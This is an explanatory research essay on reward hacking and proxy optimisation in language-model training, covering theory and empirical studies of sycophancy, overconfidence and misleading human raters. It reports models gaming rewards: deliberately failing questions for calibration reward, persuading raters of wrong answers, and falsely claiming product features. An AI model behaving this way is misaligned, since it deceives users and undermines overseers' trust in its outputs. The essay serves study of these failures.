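Even if dependence is the cause, it need not involve a feature that people dislike. The simulations of Gui and colleagues produced the same rise and fall with errors that averaged zero at every level of true value but varied more for bad outputs. Reward models might behave like this if they are less reliable on poor or unusual answers. One can test whether a feature instead raises the score while lowering true value by changing that feature, holding the rest of the answer fixed, and measuring the effect on both.

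## Why a feature that raises the score would cost true value

A feature can lower true value by using up something the output needed for another purpose. If an answer may have at most 200 words and 50 of them are compliments, only 150 remain for the explanation. The compliments are harmless in themselves, but if raters like them, the score rises while the explanation gets shorter.

### A proxy that omits something valuable

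*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a general model of this kind of competition. It represents a state of the world as a list of numerical attributes, each with a minimum. Raising any attribute increases true value but also uses more of a fixed supply of resources. The proxy rises with every attribute it counts, but it omits at least one. An optimiser changes the state step by step, always within the resource limit, until the proxy is as high as it can go.

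Their first theorem states that if this process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. Otherwise, the optimiser could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy counts, and raise the proxy further, so the state would not be final.

Their example is a system that recommends online content. True value is the sum of ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. An even split gives 5 of each, for a true value of 20. A proxy that counts only revenue and engagement is highest when those two are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero, which gives a true value of 14.1. In their simulation, true value rose at first and then fell below its starting level, whichever two attributes the proxy counted.

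Two attributes are enough to follow the error along the way. Let V = √s₁ + √s₂, let the proxy be U = √s₁, and let s₁ and s₂ share a budget of 10. Start at s₁ = 2 and move budget from s₂ to s₁:

| s₁ | s₂ | Proxy U | True value V | Error X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 | −2.83 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 | −2.24 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 | −1.41 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 0 |

The proxy leaves out √s₂ of the true value, so its error is −√s₂, which rises along the whole path. True value rises with the error until s₁ = 5, then falls while the error keeps rising. The proxy is most accurate at the worst point on this path, because the value it omits has fallen to zero there.

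Unlike in the linear trade-off model, the effect of an extra point of score on value changes as s₁ grows. It equals 1 − √(s₁/s₂), so an extra point of score adds half a point of value at s₁ = 2, adds nothing at s₁ = 5, and removes a full point at s₁ = 8. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the value gained per unit of extra cost an attribute's *sensitivity*. Moving budget to s₁ raises value as long as s₁ has the higher sensitivity, and the two sensitivities are equal at s₁ = 5.

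### Steering and selecting

The optimiser in this model steers a single state. But selection can only choose among outputs that a model already produces, so its result depends on how common each kind of output is.

Suppose first that random outputs all use the full budget, with s₁ spread evenly between 0 and 10. Suppose instead that they are spread evenly over the whole feasible set, so that many leave part of the budget unused. Selecting on the same proxy, √s₁, then gives these mean values of V:

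| Share of outputs kept | All outputs use the full budget | Outputs anywhere in the feasible set |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Top half | 4.22 | 3.69 |
| Top 10% | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Top 1% | 3.37 | 3.59 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.23 | 3.43 |
| Top 0.01% | 3.18 | 3.32 |

When every output uses the full budget, keeping the top-scoring half gains no true value, and any stricter selection loses some. When outputs vary in how much of the budget they use, a high score partly indicates that an output wasted less, so selecting for it favours true value. Selection then does worse than random only when it keeps fewer than about one output in 2,900, and even in the limit the loss is small. If some of a language model's answers are more careful than others, mild selection may mostly find the careful ones, even with a proxy that would be harmful to optimise fully.

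Steering has no such protection once the slack is gone. An optimiser that improves an output step by step can reach a state that would almost never turn up by chance, as the automated search against Starling 7B-alpha did. So it matters whether training is more like steering or selection. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* notes that reinforcement learning moves much further from the original model than best-of-n does for the same amount of optimisation. But in the discussion below the essay, one of its writers points out that in the experiments of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, the gains and the later losses came at the same relative rate under both methods, and therefore assumes by default that training does about as well as selection.

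### When does losing the omitted attributes do harm?

The best state by true value can have an omitted attribute at its minimum. Suppose true value is V = x + 2y, where x and y can't be negative and their sum can't exceed 5, and the proxy counts only y. Optimising the proxy reduces x to zero and raises y to 5. This also maximises V, because each unit of y adds twice as much to V as a unit of x and uses the same amount of the limit.

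Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives a condition under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually takes true value below any chosen level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall low enough. For every level of true value, the set of states that are within the budget and reach at least that level, ignoring the attributes' minimums, must be compact, which here means closed and limited in every direction. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must either break the budget or push value below that level. Conversely, without compactness this guarantee fails for some proxy.

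The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) that this is the wrong condition. Neth considers a true value V = x + y with the budget 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, minimums of zero, and a proxy that counts only x. The compactness condition holds, and optimizing the proxy always leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. This lowers true value from 6 to 4.25 if the starting point is (3, 3), but raises it from 4 to 4.25 if the starting point is (2, 2). The minimum of y prevents further loss. If y could fall to −10, optimizing the same proxy would lead to a true value of about −5.7. The condition is too weak in this respect, because it doesn't guarantee harm at the minimums that attributes actually have.

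Neth also finds it too strong, because it excludes every measure of value with a lower limit, and proxies can plainly fail even when value has such a limit. The square-root example is one such case, since its V can never fall below zero.

Neth's preferred condition, *Actual Balance*, requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum at the start, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the start. The first theorem then implies that full optimisation of the proxy leaves things worse than they were at the start. The square-root example meets this condition when it starts at s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 8, since V is 4.24 there and at most 3.16 when s₂ is zero. It doesn't meet it when it starts at s₁ = s₂ = 2, with six units of budget unspent, and full optimisation then raises V from 2.83 to 3.16.

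Given the first theorem, Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. It is still useful because one can check it without knowing the path the optimiser will take. Like the original theorem, it gives no estimate of how much optimisation it takes before harm begins.

A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* raises a more basic objection, that the model leaves no room for changes that improve one thing without hurting another. This is only partly right. Such changes are possible while budget remains, as the start at s₁ = s₂ = 2 illustrates. But the model assumes that an optimiser can always give up a little of one attribute to get more of another. That assumption fails if the attributes depend on each other. For example, a recommender can't maximise ad revenue with no community well-being if users leave the site once its community decays. The theorem derives the harm from unavoidable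 trade-offs, so whether a real proxy has them is a separate, empirical question.

Adding the missing attributes to the proxy may not be enough either. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study proxies that count everything of value but trade one attribute for another at the wrong rate. In the square-root example, the proxy 3√s₁ + √s₂ is highest at s₁ = 9, where V is 4.00, down from 4.24 at the start. They prove that if the feasible set is bounded, then for any given point on the frontier, where one attribute can improve only if another gets worse, some proxy of this kind leads to it. The worst outcome is therefore the frontier point with the lowest V, which is 3.16 in this example. Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them.

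Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest updating the proxy as the state changes. If the proxy always counts the attributes with the highest sensitivity, and the optimiser wastes nothing, each small enough step increases true value. Neth objects that this requires measuring every attribute and its effect on true value, and that people use proxies because they can't do that. Neth prefers to stop when things seem to be getting worse and look for a better proxy. This requires knowing only whether true value is rising or falling, but it may not find the best state.

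### Competition for a limited amount of change

In a toy model by Kwa and colleagues, the developer caps KL divergence from the original model. Training can adjust the true quality of the responses, how often the model hacks the reward by producing a response with an enormous proxy error, and how large that error is. To raise the mean score, training can make the hacks more severe and stay within the cap by making them rarer or giving up quality. Once the mean score is large, giving up quality lowers it far less than hacking less often does. Kwa and colleagues therefore think true value is likely to end up near the prior mean.

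Suppose quality is normal with standard deviation 1, one response in a billion has an error of 1,000, independently of quality, and the cap is 0.5. Using the whole allowance to improve quality raises both true value and the mean score by 1 point. Using it all on hacks makes about 3% of responses hacks, which raises the mean score by about 31 points. The split that maximizes the mean score improves quality by only about 0.02.

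Quality loses this competition, but true value doesn't fall below its starting level, because the allowance was used only for improvements on the original model. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, by contrast, the omitted attributes already receive part of the budget at the start, and the optimiser can take it away. Competition for resources can therefore cancel a gain without causing a loss, but it becomes harmful when the optimiser takes resources that were already producing value.

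### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

Time can also be the scarce resource. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies a world with three states: a common state with reward 0, an intermediate state with reward −1, and a goal state with a large reward. An agent that tries to leave the common state only rarely reaches the intermediate state. From there it can stay or go on to the goal, and after the goal it returns to the common state.

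Suppose the goal is worth 100 and an attempt to leave the common state succeeds 1% of the time. Suppose also that the proxy is correct except that it gives the intermediate step a reward of +1, because people approve of progress towards the goal. The agent's main options then have these average rewards per time step:

| Behaviour | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
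| Go on to the goal every time | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Stay at the intermediate step | −1 | 1 |

An agent that maximises the proxy stays at the intermediate step forever, which is the worst behaviour by true reward. The error is only 2 points in one state, while the goal is worth 100. But that state has the lowest true reward, and the agent can collect the extra points at every time step.

Marklund and colleagues prove this more generally for proxies that mix a state's reward with its *value*, the future reward it leads to if the agent behaves well. In the numbers above, a mixture with about 2% value is enough. For any fixed share of value, however small, the agent gets the worst possible average reward if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit.

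Ordinary reward learning can produce such mixtures. People often choose an option because of what it will lead to, but the usual method assumes they choose it for its immediate reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data on choices between single steps, this method can learn the value of each state instead of its reward. They also cite an agent trained with a learned reward on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent had to climb a ladder to fetch a key, but it stayed on the top rung.

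The theorem covers only the three-state world, and Marklund and colleagues say that their exact definition of a mixture is probably too strict for real systems. They expect similar failures where the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and some useful but unrewarding state is easy to stay in. A single answer to a factual question doesn't fit this description well, but a long course of tutoring or therapy might, if the proxy rewards each sign of progress and the rewards stop once the student or patient no longer needs help.

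### Is independence a fair assumption?

These mechanisms all make error depend on true value, but they don't show how strongly it does so in practice. Thomas Kwa has defended independence as a reasonable toy assumption. Some properties of a plan, such as a solution to a real problem, raise its rating by making it better, while sophisticated words or an optimistic tone can raise it for no good reason. A property that causes an extremely large error, for example by tricking a rater into typing a huge number, is probably specialised for that purpose, so Kwa sees little reason for it to affect true value much in either direction.

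A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* finds it implausible that a proxy's error is independent of true value, because a proxy behaves differently outside the conditions for which people chose it. Smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but not in a world where lifelike dummies far outnumber people. An expert's opinion of a research proposal is usually informative, but not if the proposal contains extremely skilful manipulation. The reviewer argues that in such conditions proxy and value may be unrelated or even negatively correlated.

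The smile example supports the weaker claim better than the stronger one. If dummies merely outnumber people, smiles stop carrying information about happiness, and selecting for them is useless. For smiles to indicate less happiness, as the stronger claim requires, the dummies would have to compete with people for resources such as space or materials, and the example doesn't include that competition.

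The essay doesn't really dispute that dependence matters. It says that more complicated plans probably vary more in true value and are harder to evaluate, which would make the size of the error depend on the plan. It also describes failures in extreme conditions as more important overall than the kind it models, and refers readers to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell for those. Its reason for assuming independence is that it is more interesting that optimisation could fail even then.

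Kwa's argument is strongest for features that can be added without displacing useful content. A trick that has no direct effect on value still lowers it by taking up words, time or effort that would have gone to something useful. The loss may be small, and if the feature is light-tailed, a small loss matters only under extreme selection. Independence can then be a good approximation for best-of-64 but a bad one for an optimiser that applies much more selection.

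Competition can't explain every trade-off feature, though. Changing "probably" to "certainly" adds no words and leaves the rest of an answer unchanged. If that change lowers true value, it does so by misleading the reader. Finding out how often this happens requires measuring how people and models respond to confident answers.

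## Approval that rewards agreement and confidence

When training raises approval, correctness may stay flat or fall. A flat result fits error that is independent of correctness, which can cancel the gain from selection but can't push correctness below its starting level. Correctness falls below that level only if right answers are less likely to be selected than wrong ones.

The test works best for best-of-n, because training can also damage a model for reasons unrelated to the score, such as unstable optimisation. A fall during training is therefore more convincing if we can see how wrong answers earned higher scores.

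### How a rater's bias becomes a reward gap

Suppose a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds that the answer is probably yes. An answer that agrees is wrong, so a rater who prefers it rewards an error. Shapira and colleagues define a model's sycophancy as the probability that it endorses the user's stated or implied view, averaged over prompts in which that view is false. Mistakes that the model would make without any hint of the user's view don't count.

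For each prompt of this kind, Shapira and colleagues divide the possible answers into agreeing and correcting ones. In the Bradley–Terry model, the usual way to fit a reward model to pairwise comparisons, the first answer's score minus the second's equals the log-odds that raters prefer the first. The researchers prove that the mean score of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers therefore equals the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, across pairs with one answer of each kind. If raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in every such pair, the gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

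A reward model can score corrections higher on average even when raters prefer agreeing answers in most comparisons. Suppose nine-tenths of the agreeing answers beat any correction 60% of the time, and the other tenth win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of their comparisons with corrections, but their average log-odds of winning are −0.09, so the reward model gives them a slightly lower average score.

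The equality assumes unlimited data and preferences that fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Shapira and colleagues bound the effect of a poor fit. If all probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, and the model is off by an average of 2 percentage points in mixed pairs, the gap can be at most 0.22 smaller than the average log-odds. A uniform preference for agreement of 56% or more would still guarantee a gap in favour of agreement.

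Raters might prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, without testing it, that the second cause is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, and that independent raters would therefore produce less sycophantic models.

### From the reward gap to the model's answers

Let p be the share of unselected answers that agree with the false belief, and let M_a and M_c be the averages of e^(U/β) among agreeing and correcting answers. From the covariance identity, Shapira and colleagues derive the change in p under exponential reweighting:

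p(1 − p) · (M_a − M_c) / E[e^(U/β)].

(Their β is the reciprocal of this one.) Agreement becomes more common exactly when M_a is larger than M_c. The factor p(1 − p) limits the change for a model that rarely agrees with falsehoods to begin with. If M_a is twice M_c, an agreement rate of 50% rises to 67%, but a rate of 1% rises only to 2%.

When optimisation is weak (large β), the condition reduces to comparing mean scores, so agreement grows if agreeing answers score higher on average. A few very high scores can reverse the direction of this change under strong optimisation.

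Suppose half of all answers agree with the user and half correct the user. Every correction scores 1. Of the agreeing answers, 95% score 0 and the other 5% score 5, perhaps because they are unusually warm and fluent. Agreeing answers have a mean score of only 0.25, so weak optimisation reduces their share, to 47% at β = 4. As β falls and optimisation strengthens, their share passes 50% near β = 1.8 and reaches 75% at β = 1. Similarly, best-of-n picks an agreeing answer only 14% of the time at n = 5, but more than half the time from n = 28 onwards. Shapira and colleagues give the opposite case, in which a few outstanding corrections eventually outweigh a general preference for agreement.

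The raters who firmly rejected a tenth of the agreeing answers give a less contrived example of the reversal. If all corrections score 0, the acceptable agreeing answers score 0.41 and the rejected ones −4.6. Corrections score higher on average, but optimisation quickly discards the rejected answers, and agreement starts to gain once β falls below about 10. At β = 1, the share of agreeing answers has risen from 50% to 57%. A reward model can therefore pass a check of mean scores and still make the language model more sycophantic, even when no agreeing answer has an extremely high score.

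### What the experiments found

To see how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues used an existing set of factual questions in which the user either adds a hint, such as a suggested answer, or challenges the model's first reply. They generated 128 answers to each prompt, half from a model instructed to support the user's view and half from the same model instructed to be accurate. Three open reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored the answers.

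The agreeing answers had the higher mean score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, regardless of size. It was slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first reply than when the user only suggested an answer.

The gap also predicted the effect of selection. The researchers sorted the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-n with a different language model. On prompts where the gap favoured agreement, the share of sycophantic answers rose with n, and on the others it fell. When the prompt contained a false hint, that rise meant a fall in correctness of a kind that independent error can't produce. But most gaps favoured correction, so this result applies to a minority of prompts and doesn't show that best-of-n makes answers worse overall.

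They also compared a language model before and after reinforcement learning and found more sycophancy afterwards across the full set of prompts. This comparison covers only one pair of existing open models, and the reward used in training may not have been one of the three whose gaps they measured.

Some of the measured gap may reflect style instead of agreement. A model instructed to support the user probably also writes more warmly and hedges less, and the researchers didn't control for length or sentiment. Agreement also may not be a mistake on every prompt. One listed template suggests the correct answer, and one sample prompt asks for the model's favourite colour.

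### The agreement penalty

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the score of every agreeing answer to a prompt with a false view. The right size is

λ = β · log(M_a / M_c),

or zero if this is negative. They prove that training with this penalty returns agreement exactly to its original rate wherever it would have risen. Of all models that meet this constraint, the result is the one with the smallest KL divergence from the model that ordinary training would have produced.

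In the example with a few very high-scoring agreeing answers, a penalty of about 1.12 at β = 1 brings agreement back from 75% to 50%. It lowers the original training objective, including its KL term, slightly, from 1.71 to 1.56.

But the penalty only controls how often the model agrees. It lowers the scores of all agreeing answers to a prompt by the same amount, so it doesn't change their ranking. In the example, 89% of the agreeing answers that remain are the very high-scoring kind, compared with 5% before training. If those answers score well because they are persuasive, users will hear falsehoods as often as before but in a more convincing form. The constraint also allows whatever sycophancy the original model had.

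A developer would need to know which prompts contain a false belief and which answers endorse it. Endorsement can be subtle, as when an answer presents only the facts that suit the user, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Choosing a separate λ for each prompt would also take a lot of work. Shapira and colleagues offer a single λ for all prompts, but this holds agreement constant only on average, so agreement could still rise on some prompts. They didn't train a model with either version, but they cite earlier experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made best-of-n less sycophantic.

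### How strongly do people prefer agreement?

Recent evidence suggests that human preference for agreement is weaker and less uniform than many accounts of sycophancy assume. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three public collections of human comparisons. An automated grader rated how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table gives the chance that the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the chance that it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

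| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is for agreement with valid claims. The preference directly rewards error only when the claims are invalid, and in that case results differ between datasets. In Chatbot Arena, where users judge answers to their own prompts, people strongly preferred answers that agreed with invalid claims. In Community Alignment, which sampled annotators from five countries to study diverse values, people slightly preferred answers that agreed less with such claims.

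This is loosely consistent with the conjecture that people judge answers to their own prompts less critically, but the datasets also differ in questions, instructions and participants. These margins count wins but not how decisive each win was, so they also don't establish the sign of a reward gap. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that a reward model might also learn from the many valid claims to reward agreement in general, and then reward agreement with invalid claims too.

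Automated judges can add their own bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, including empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with grading instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 steps, emphasis had produced 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than suppression. With randomly chosen values, the effect went in both directions. Because the comparison is between two trained models, it doesn't show whether either became worse than before training.

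Sycophancy also has causes outside the reward. Across 14 models, placing a user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points without any further training.

### Reward models that prefer stated confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favour confident answers. They gave one copy of each answer a random confidence score from 7 to 10 out of 10, and an otherwise identical copy a random score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the more confident copy, whether people had chosen or rejected the answer itself.

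A bonus that is the same for good and bad answers is close to independent error, and the training results fit that description. Leng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning generally raised accuracy but worsened calibration. The gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy grew, and confidence became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. If true value includes honest confidence, then one component of it fell even though accuracy improved.

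They propose two remedies that need no answer key. One retrains the reward model to give higher scores to high confidence on answers people chose and to low confidence on answers they rejected. On the mathematics test GSM8K, this cut the calibration error of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 6.4 points and raised accuracy by 2.7 points compared with ordinary training.

The other remedy scores the answer without its confidence statement and then adds an adjustment. If R is that score, A the running average of such scores, and s the stated confidence between 0 and 1, the reward is

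R + 2 · (R − A) · (s − 0.5).

Confidence now raises the reward only for answers that score above average. But because the adjustment is linear in s, the best choice is always complete confidence or none. And at s = 0 the reward equals A whatever the value of R, so a terrible answer with no confidence gets the same reward as a mediocre one. Despite this, accuracy in the experiments was similar to or better than with ordinary training. Both remedies also rely on ratings to decide which answers deserve confidence, so an answer that fools raters would still be treated as deserving it.

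Later work supports the finding that stated confidence can be largely unrelated to correctness. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces overconfident statements to a small group of internal components that respond little to whether the answer is right. Altering ten of them substantially improved calibration. All the models had been instruction-tuned, and the paper leaves open how much of the mechanism came from that tuning.

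Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers to their writers' ages and genders. In five of the six, stated confidence was unrelated to correctness or was higher for wrong matches. Three models did no better than guessing while reporting 73–88% confidence. The most accurate model, Claude Fable 5, got 94% of its matches right but reported an average confidence of only 67%. Lee used only three texts and chose ones whose style was misleading about the writer's age, so the study shows that current models' confidence can be a very poor guide to correctness, but not how often it is.

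### Rewarding confidence and correctness together

When an answer key is available, developers can reward a model for being right and for stating an accurate probability that it is right. If they weight the accuracy of the probability too heavily, the model can earn more by answering wrongly on purpose.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, study this problem. One family of rewards uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability c and the outcome. A right answer earns 1 − k(1 − c)² and a wrong one −kc², where k sets the weight on calibration. A model with probability p of being right does best to state c = p if it tries to answer, and its expected reward is then

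p − k · p(1 − p).

With k = 1, the expected score is p², which always rises with the chance of being right. With k = 2, it is p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is between 0 and one half. A model with a 40% chance of being right then has an expected score of −0.08 if it makes an honest attempt. It can score 0, with perfect calibration, by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating zero confidence.

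Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking. They prove that a reward prevents it if three conditions hold: higher confidence raises the reward for right answers and lowers it for wrong ones, reporting honest confidence always maximizes expected reward, and the expected reward from honesty rises with the chance of being right. Rewards in the Brier family meet these conditions only if k is at most 1. A logarithmic score with the same weight on correctness is easier to game than the Brier score with k = 2, because failing deliberately gives a higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%.

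They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with each reward and measured its accuracy:

| Reward | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, hard | DeepMath, easy | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 21% | 53% | 32% |
| Brier, k = 1 | 63% | 20% | 51% | 31% |
| Brier, k = 2 | 53% | 10% | 0% | 32% |
| Logarithmic | 20% | 2% | 0% | 27% |

The zeros are a clear case of falling correctness. The negative dependence arises because the formula rewards a deliberate failure on a hard question more than an honest attempt. With k = 2, accuracy on HotpotQA-Modified fell by about half on hard questions and by a sixth on easy ones, relative to training on correctness only. This suggests that the model was selectively failing questions.

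The incentive alone doesn't predict how much accuracy falls, though. On hard BigMath questions the model was right only a third of the time, so deliberate failure should often have increased its reward, yet with k = 2 it lost almost no accuracy. Part of the accuracy drop elsewhere came from replies such as "Unknown" with zero confidence, which count as wrong here but may be preferable to a confident mistake.

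The problem is fairly easy to avoid. In most cases, rewards that met the three conditions gave accuracy close to that of training on correctness alone, and they usually gave better calibration. Tan and colleagues also found no sign of hacking when they gave the logarithmic score a much smaller weight.

A reward that can't be gamed may still teach the model little about which of its answers are right. According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), fewer than 5% of responses from three untrained models stated a confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers mostly had high confidence too. Training can only reinforce statements the model produces, so it rarely had a low-confidence statement to reward. The calibration error fell, but confidence stayed bunched at a few high values and got no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.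 In the extreme case, a model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% is perfectly calibrated, yet choosing its most confident answer is no better than choosing at random.

### Rising approval with flat correctness

The best-known evidence that training for approval misleads people comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The study trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then paid people to judge the results within 3 minutes per answer or 10 minutes per program. In the story task, the models chose between two answers and argued for their choice. The study used two reward models for this task, one trained on judgments of such arguments and the other on general preferences in Chatbot Arena. In the programming task, the models were rewarded for passing the two simplest tests.

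Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points and correctness hardly changed. With the reward model trained on judgments of arguments, the raters' error rate went from 42.9% to 58.5%. With the general one it went from 40.8% to 48.2%, and for programs from 31.3% to 45.7%. If correctness stayed exactly constant, these figures imply the following changes, in percentage points of all outputs:

| Setting | Approved | Right and approved | Wrong and approved |
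|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for arguments | +6 | −5 | +11 |
| Stories, general reward model | +9 | +1 | +8 |
| Programs | +14 | 0 | +14 |

Nearly all of the extra approval therefore went to wrong outputs. In the programming task, for example, trained models wrote faulty programs that were harder to read and still passed the raters' own tests.

Correctness stayed flat, which independent error could explain. The raters' error rate of 58.5% is harder to explain that way, because with two possible answers and about half of the model's choices right, independent error can raise the rate to 50% but no higher. A rate above 50% means that the raters approved wrong answers more often than right ones, so selecting further on their approval would have lowered correctness, even though the training did not. With 250 questions, the difference from 50% is larger than chance would normally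 produce, but it appeared in only one of the three settings.

A more recent critique casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts) that the reward models for the story questions never saw the story. The language model saw only the beginning, which in about 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. When they reproduced the original set-up, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

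If neither model can see the story, the reward model can judge only how convincing an argument sounds and the language model has no way to become more accurate, so accuracy is almost guaranteed to stay flat. Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model, but gave both models the full story and used a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they used the newer model without the full story, accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the gain came from access to the story.

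They didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether raters would still have become less accurate. They also corrected only one of the three settings. In the programming task, the language model had seen incomplete versions of about a third of the problems, and a tight length limit may have encouraged dense code. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real raters can't check long documents either. That is a reasonable defence of leaving the story out of the reward model's input, but not out of the language model's. The original result still shows that training against uninformed raters can produce persuasion without accuracy, but it's no longer good evidence that this happens when the model has the information it needs to answer correctly.

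### Falling correctness

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, report a clear fall in shoppers' utility. Their language model advised simulated shoppers who couldn't see the products' features and had to rely on it. A shopper's utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature. For a suitable product, it was the lowest available price divided by the price paid. A larger language model played the shoppers and rated the advice immediately after each conversation.

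As training went on, satisfaction rose steadily while utility fell and eventually turned negative, so the average shopper would have done better to buy nothing. Independent error can't explain this decline. In one example of what replaced good advice, the model claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the shopper wanted when neither did. Such a false claim is a trade-off feature because it raises the rating but leads to a bad purchase.

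The remedy is to simulate the purchase and its result before asking for a rating. The advice can still affect what the shopper buys, but no longer what the rater believes about the outcome. Utility then rose during training and ended positive. In a study with human participants, models trained this way also produced higher utility and satisfaction than those trained on immediate ratings. The decline during training, however, was found with simulated raters, who may be easier or harder to fool than people.

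*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measures the association between what a model is told and what it claims, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Training for immediate user satisfaction lowered it from 0.575 to 0.269. The model's answers to separate questions about its beliefs suggest that it still had the facts but was less disposed to report them.

This is a loss of truthfulness, but the share of true claims doesn't necessarily fall. A model that praised every product would show no association between facts and claims, but it would be right about all the good products. Cramér's V also has no sign, so it can't distinguish claims that are unrelated to the truth from claims that contradict it.

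Whether correctness has fallen can also depend on how one counts missing answers. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward for citations, legal jargon and length. Accuracy dropped from 50% to 7%, but this doesn't by itself establish negative dependence, because the share of responses with a properly formatted answer also fell, from 90% to 11%. Wrong answers therefore became rarer too, falling from 40% of responses to about 4%.

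True value collapsed if a missing answer is scored as badly as a wrong one. If a right answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and a missing one 0, mean true value fell only from 0.10 to about 0.03. Sahoo and Shenk used this second scale to monitor training, and the correlation between the reward and true value stayed close to zero as the model stopped answering.

The training records suggest that responses ran out of room for the answer. The reward kept rising with length beyond the limit of 256 tokens, and responses grew until they reached it. The prompt asked for the answer on the last line, so the limit cut it off. Sahoo and Shenk can't yet say whether the model had also learned to avoid committing to an answer, which they could check by raising the limit.
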